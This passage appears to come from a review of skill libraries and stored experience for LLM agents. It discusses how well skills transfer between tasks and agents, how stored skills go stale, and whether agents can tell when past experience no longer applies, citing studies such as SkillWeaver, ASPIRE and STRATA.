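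*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. A model read an agent's failures on 16 tasks and wrote skills to prevent them. These skills raised the agent's success rate on 86 other tasks by 9 to 17 percentage points. The agent used the skills on nearly all of those tasks, and the only set that didn't help was one it never used. Two other groups of tasks, where the agent already succeeded 73% and 81% of the time, showed no such benefit because few of the failures that the skills address remained. So the skills can help on different tasks as long as the agent would make the same mistakes on them.

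In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, changing the layout or characters could slow an agent's learning even though the rules stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues had agents search 34,000 public skills. They conclude that rewriting old skills for the new task recovers much of the lost performance when the search finds reasonably relevant ones, but can't make up for missing skills.

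### Giving skills to another agent

A skill can also be unfamiliar because a different agent wrote it. Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWeaver*, tested this with web agents. SkillWeaver explores a website before it has any user requests:

1. A language model looks at the site and proposes a short skill to practise, such as identifying a pill from its colour and the letters printed on it.
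2. The agent tries it until a model judges that it has succeeded. SkillWeaver then turns the successful attempt into a Python function.
3. SkillWeaver tests the function, with invented inputs if necessary, and fixes it.

Each function's description includes the state the website must be in and a log of earlier uses, including problems, which is more than most libraries keep. Before a task, a separate step selects the relevant functions and removes any whose preconditions don't hold.

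After 160 rounds of exploration per site with GPT-4o, the success rate on WebArena rose by 31.8%. Functions from the strong agent raised a weaker agent's success rate by up to 54.3%. Both gains are relative, so a 54.3% gain would take an agent from 10% to 15.4%. The agents had already explored the test sites, so only the tasks were new.

The weaker agent may have benefited because it could call a function without working through the steps. Written skills don't have this advantage, and those that Lan and colleagues copied to weaker models often made those models perform worse.

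In *Synergy* (2026), a fresh copy of an agent received the experience that the original had gathered. The share of tasks on which the copy did worse than doing nothing fell from 21.3% to 3.8%. The new tasks were similar to the old ones, so the result shows that stored experience is useful to an agent that didn't gather it, but not that it helps with less similar tasks.

In a harder test, reported in ASPIRE, Lu and colleagues gave three skills from simulations of a one-armed robot to an agent that programmed a real robot with two arms and different commands. The real robot lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials with the relevant skill and in 13 without it. With the skill, the agent needed a tenth as many tokens to get the can program working. The robot opened or pushed a drawer in 11 of 20 trials with the relevant skill and in none without it, and placed a bowl on a plate in every trial with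 or without the skill. The researchers chose a matching skill for each task, so the agent didn't have to find the right one or recognise a wrong one.

### When skills go stale

A skill can become unsuitable even when the request stays the same. Li notes that tasks, tools, base models and safety constraints, among other things, drift while a library stays fixed. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign and still looks relevant. An embedding search cannot detect the problem, because the description of an old checkout procedure matches a request to check out just as well after the shop redesigns its website.

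Agent Skill Induction's sorting function failed in this way on Target's website, though the agent noticed. Testing each skill before storing it, as ASPIRE does, doesn't prevent the problem either, because ASPIRE never retests stored skills.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly stored skills stop working. *When the World Is the Test Suite* found no robot study that changed the camera, the robot or its commands in a controlled way and counted how many stored skills still worked. The closest result is for whole programs rather than individual skills: SEAR's programs for one set of household tasks scored 94.4% under normal conditions and 66.0% when the researchers secretly introduced hardware faults.

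An outdated belief can hurt an agent's performance within minutes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) studies agents playing puzzle games whose rules they have to discover. In one game, the player moves two markers, and the control that brings them together in level 4 is reversed in level 5 and switches back in level 6. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 assumed in level 5 that the control still worked as it had in level 4.

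The runs differed in how the agent repaired its scripts. In one, it replaced the old direction with the new one, so the script was wrong again in level 6. In the other two, it made the direction a parameter to set each time, and at level 6 it tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. Agent Workflow Memory replaces product names with variables for a similar reason, but in these runs the agent had first assumed that the direction was a fixed rule of the game.

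### Whether an agent can tell that its experience no longer applies

An agent could avoid much of this harm if it could detect when to ignore its store. The most obvious signal is a low similarity score, which means that no stored task is close. In Anti-Persistence, if the ten or so nearest past tasks have an average similarity below 0.7, the harness stops using them to choose among its four options and picks the option with the best overall record. It may still give the agent old trajectories.

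How similar two tasks look can mislead an agent about whether experience from one will help with the other. The ScienceWorld agent retrieved a procedure that looked very similar to the one it needed but had the opposite goal. In Learn2Play Bench, tasks looked different but had the same rules.

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) tested a more refined score, which estimates a skill's usefulness from the text of the skill and the task. The researchers split libraries in half by this score, and agents limited to the higher-scoring half solved more tasks in all six comparisons. But the score barely changed between easy and hard tasks, although the agents' results differed severalfold. An agent can therefore use the score to choose the best skills available, but not to judge whether they will be enough to solve the task.

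*STRATA* links stored entries that have opposing goals, so that retrieving one also retrieves a warning about what to avoid and the experience with the right goal. With these links, the ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 96.7. The system found the right warning in all three trap tasks that the researchers checked, but success depended on whether the base model followed it. The links cover only conflicts that a person or a rule has identified in advance.

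An agent often learns more by acting and observing the result than by comparing texts. In the level 6 runs where Opus tried both directions, it needed only a few actions to find the right one. In Hathidara's household experiments, the agent's confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones much better after the first few steps. An agent can test an old procedure this way only if a wrong first step does little harm and the agent doubts the procedure enough to test it. The ScienceWorld agent with the opposite procedure followed it without testing it and scored −100.
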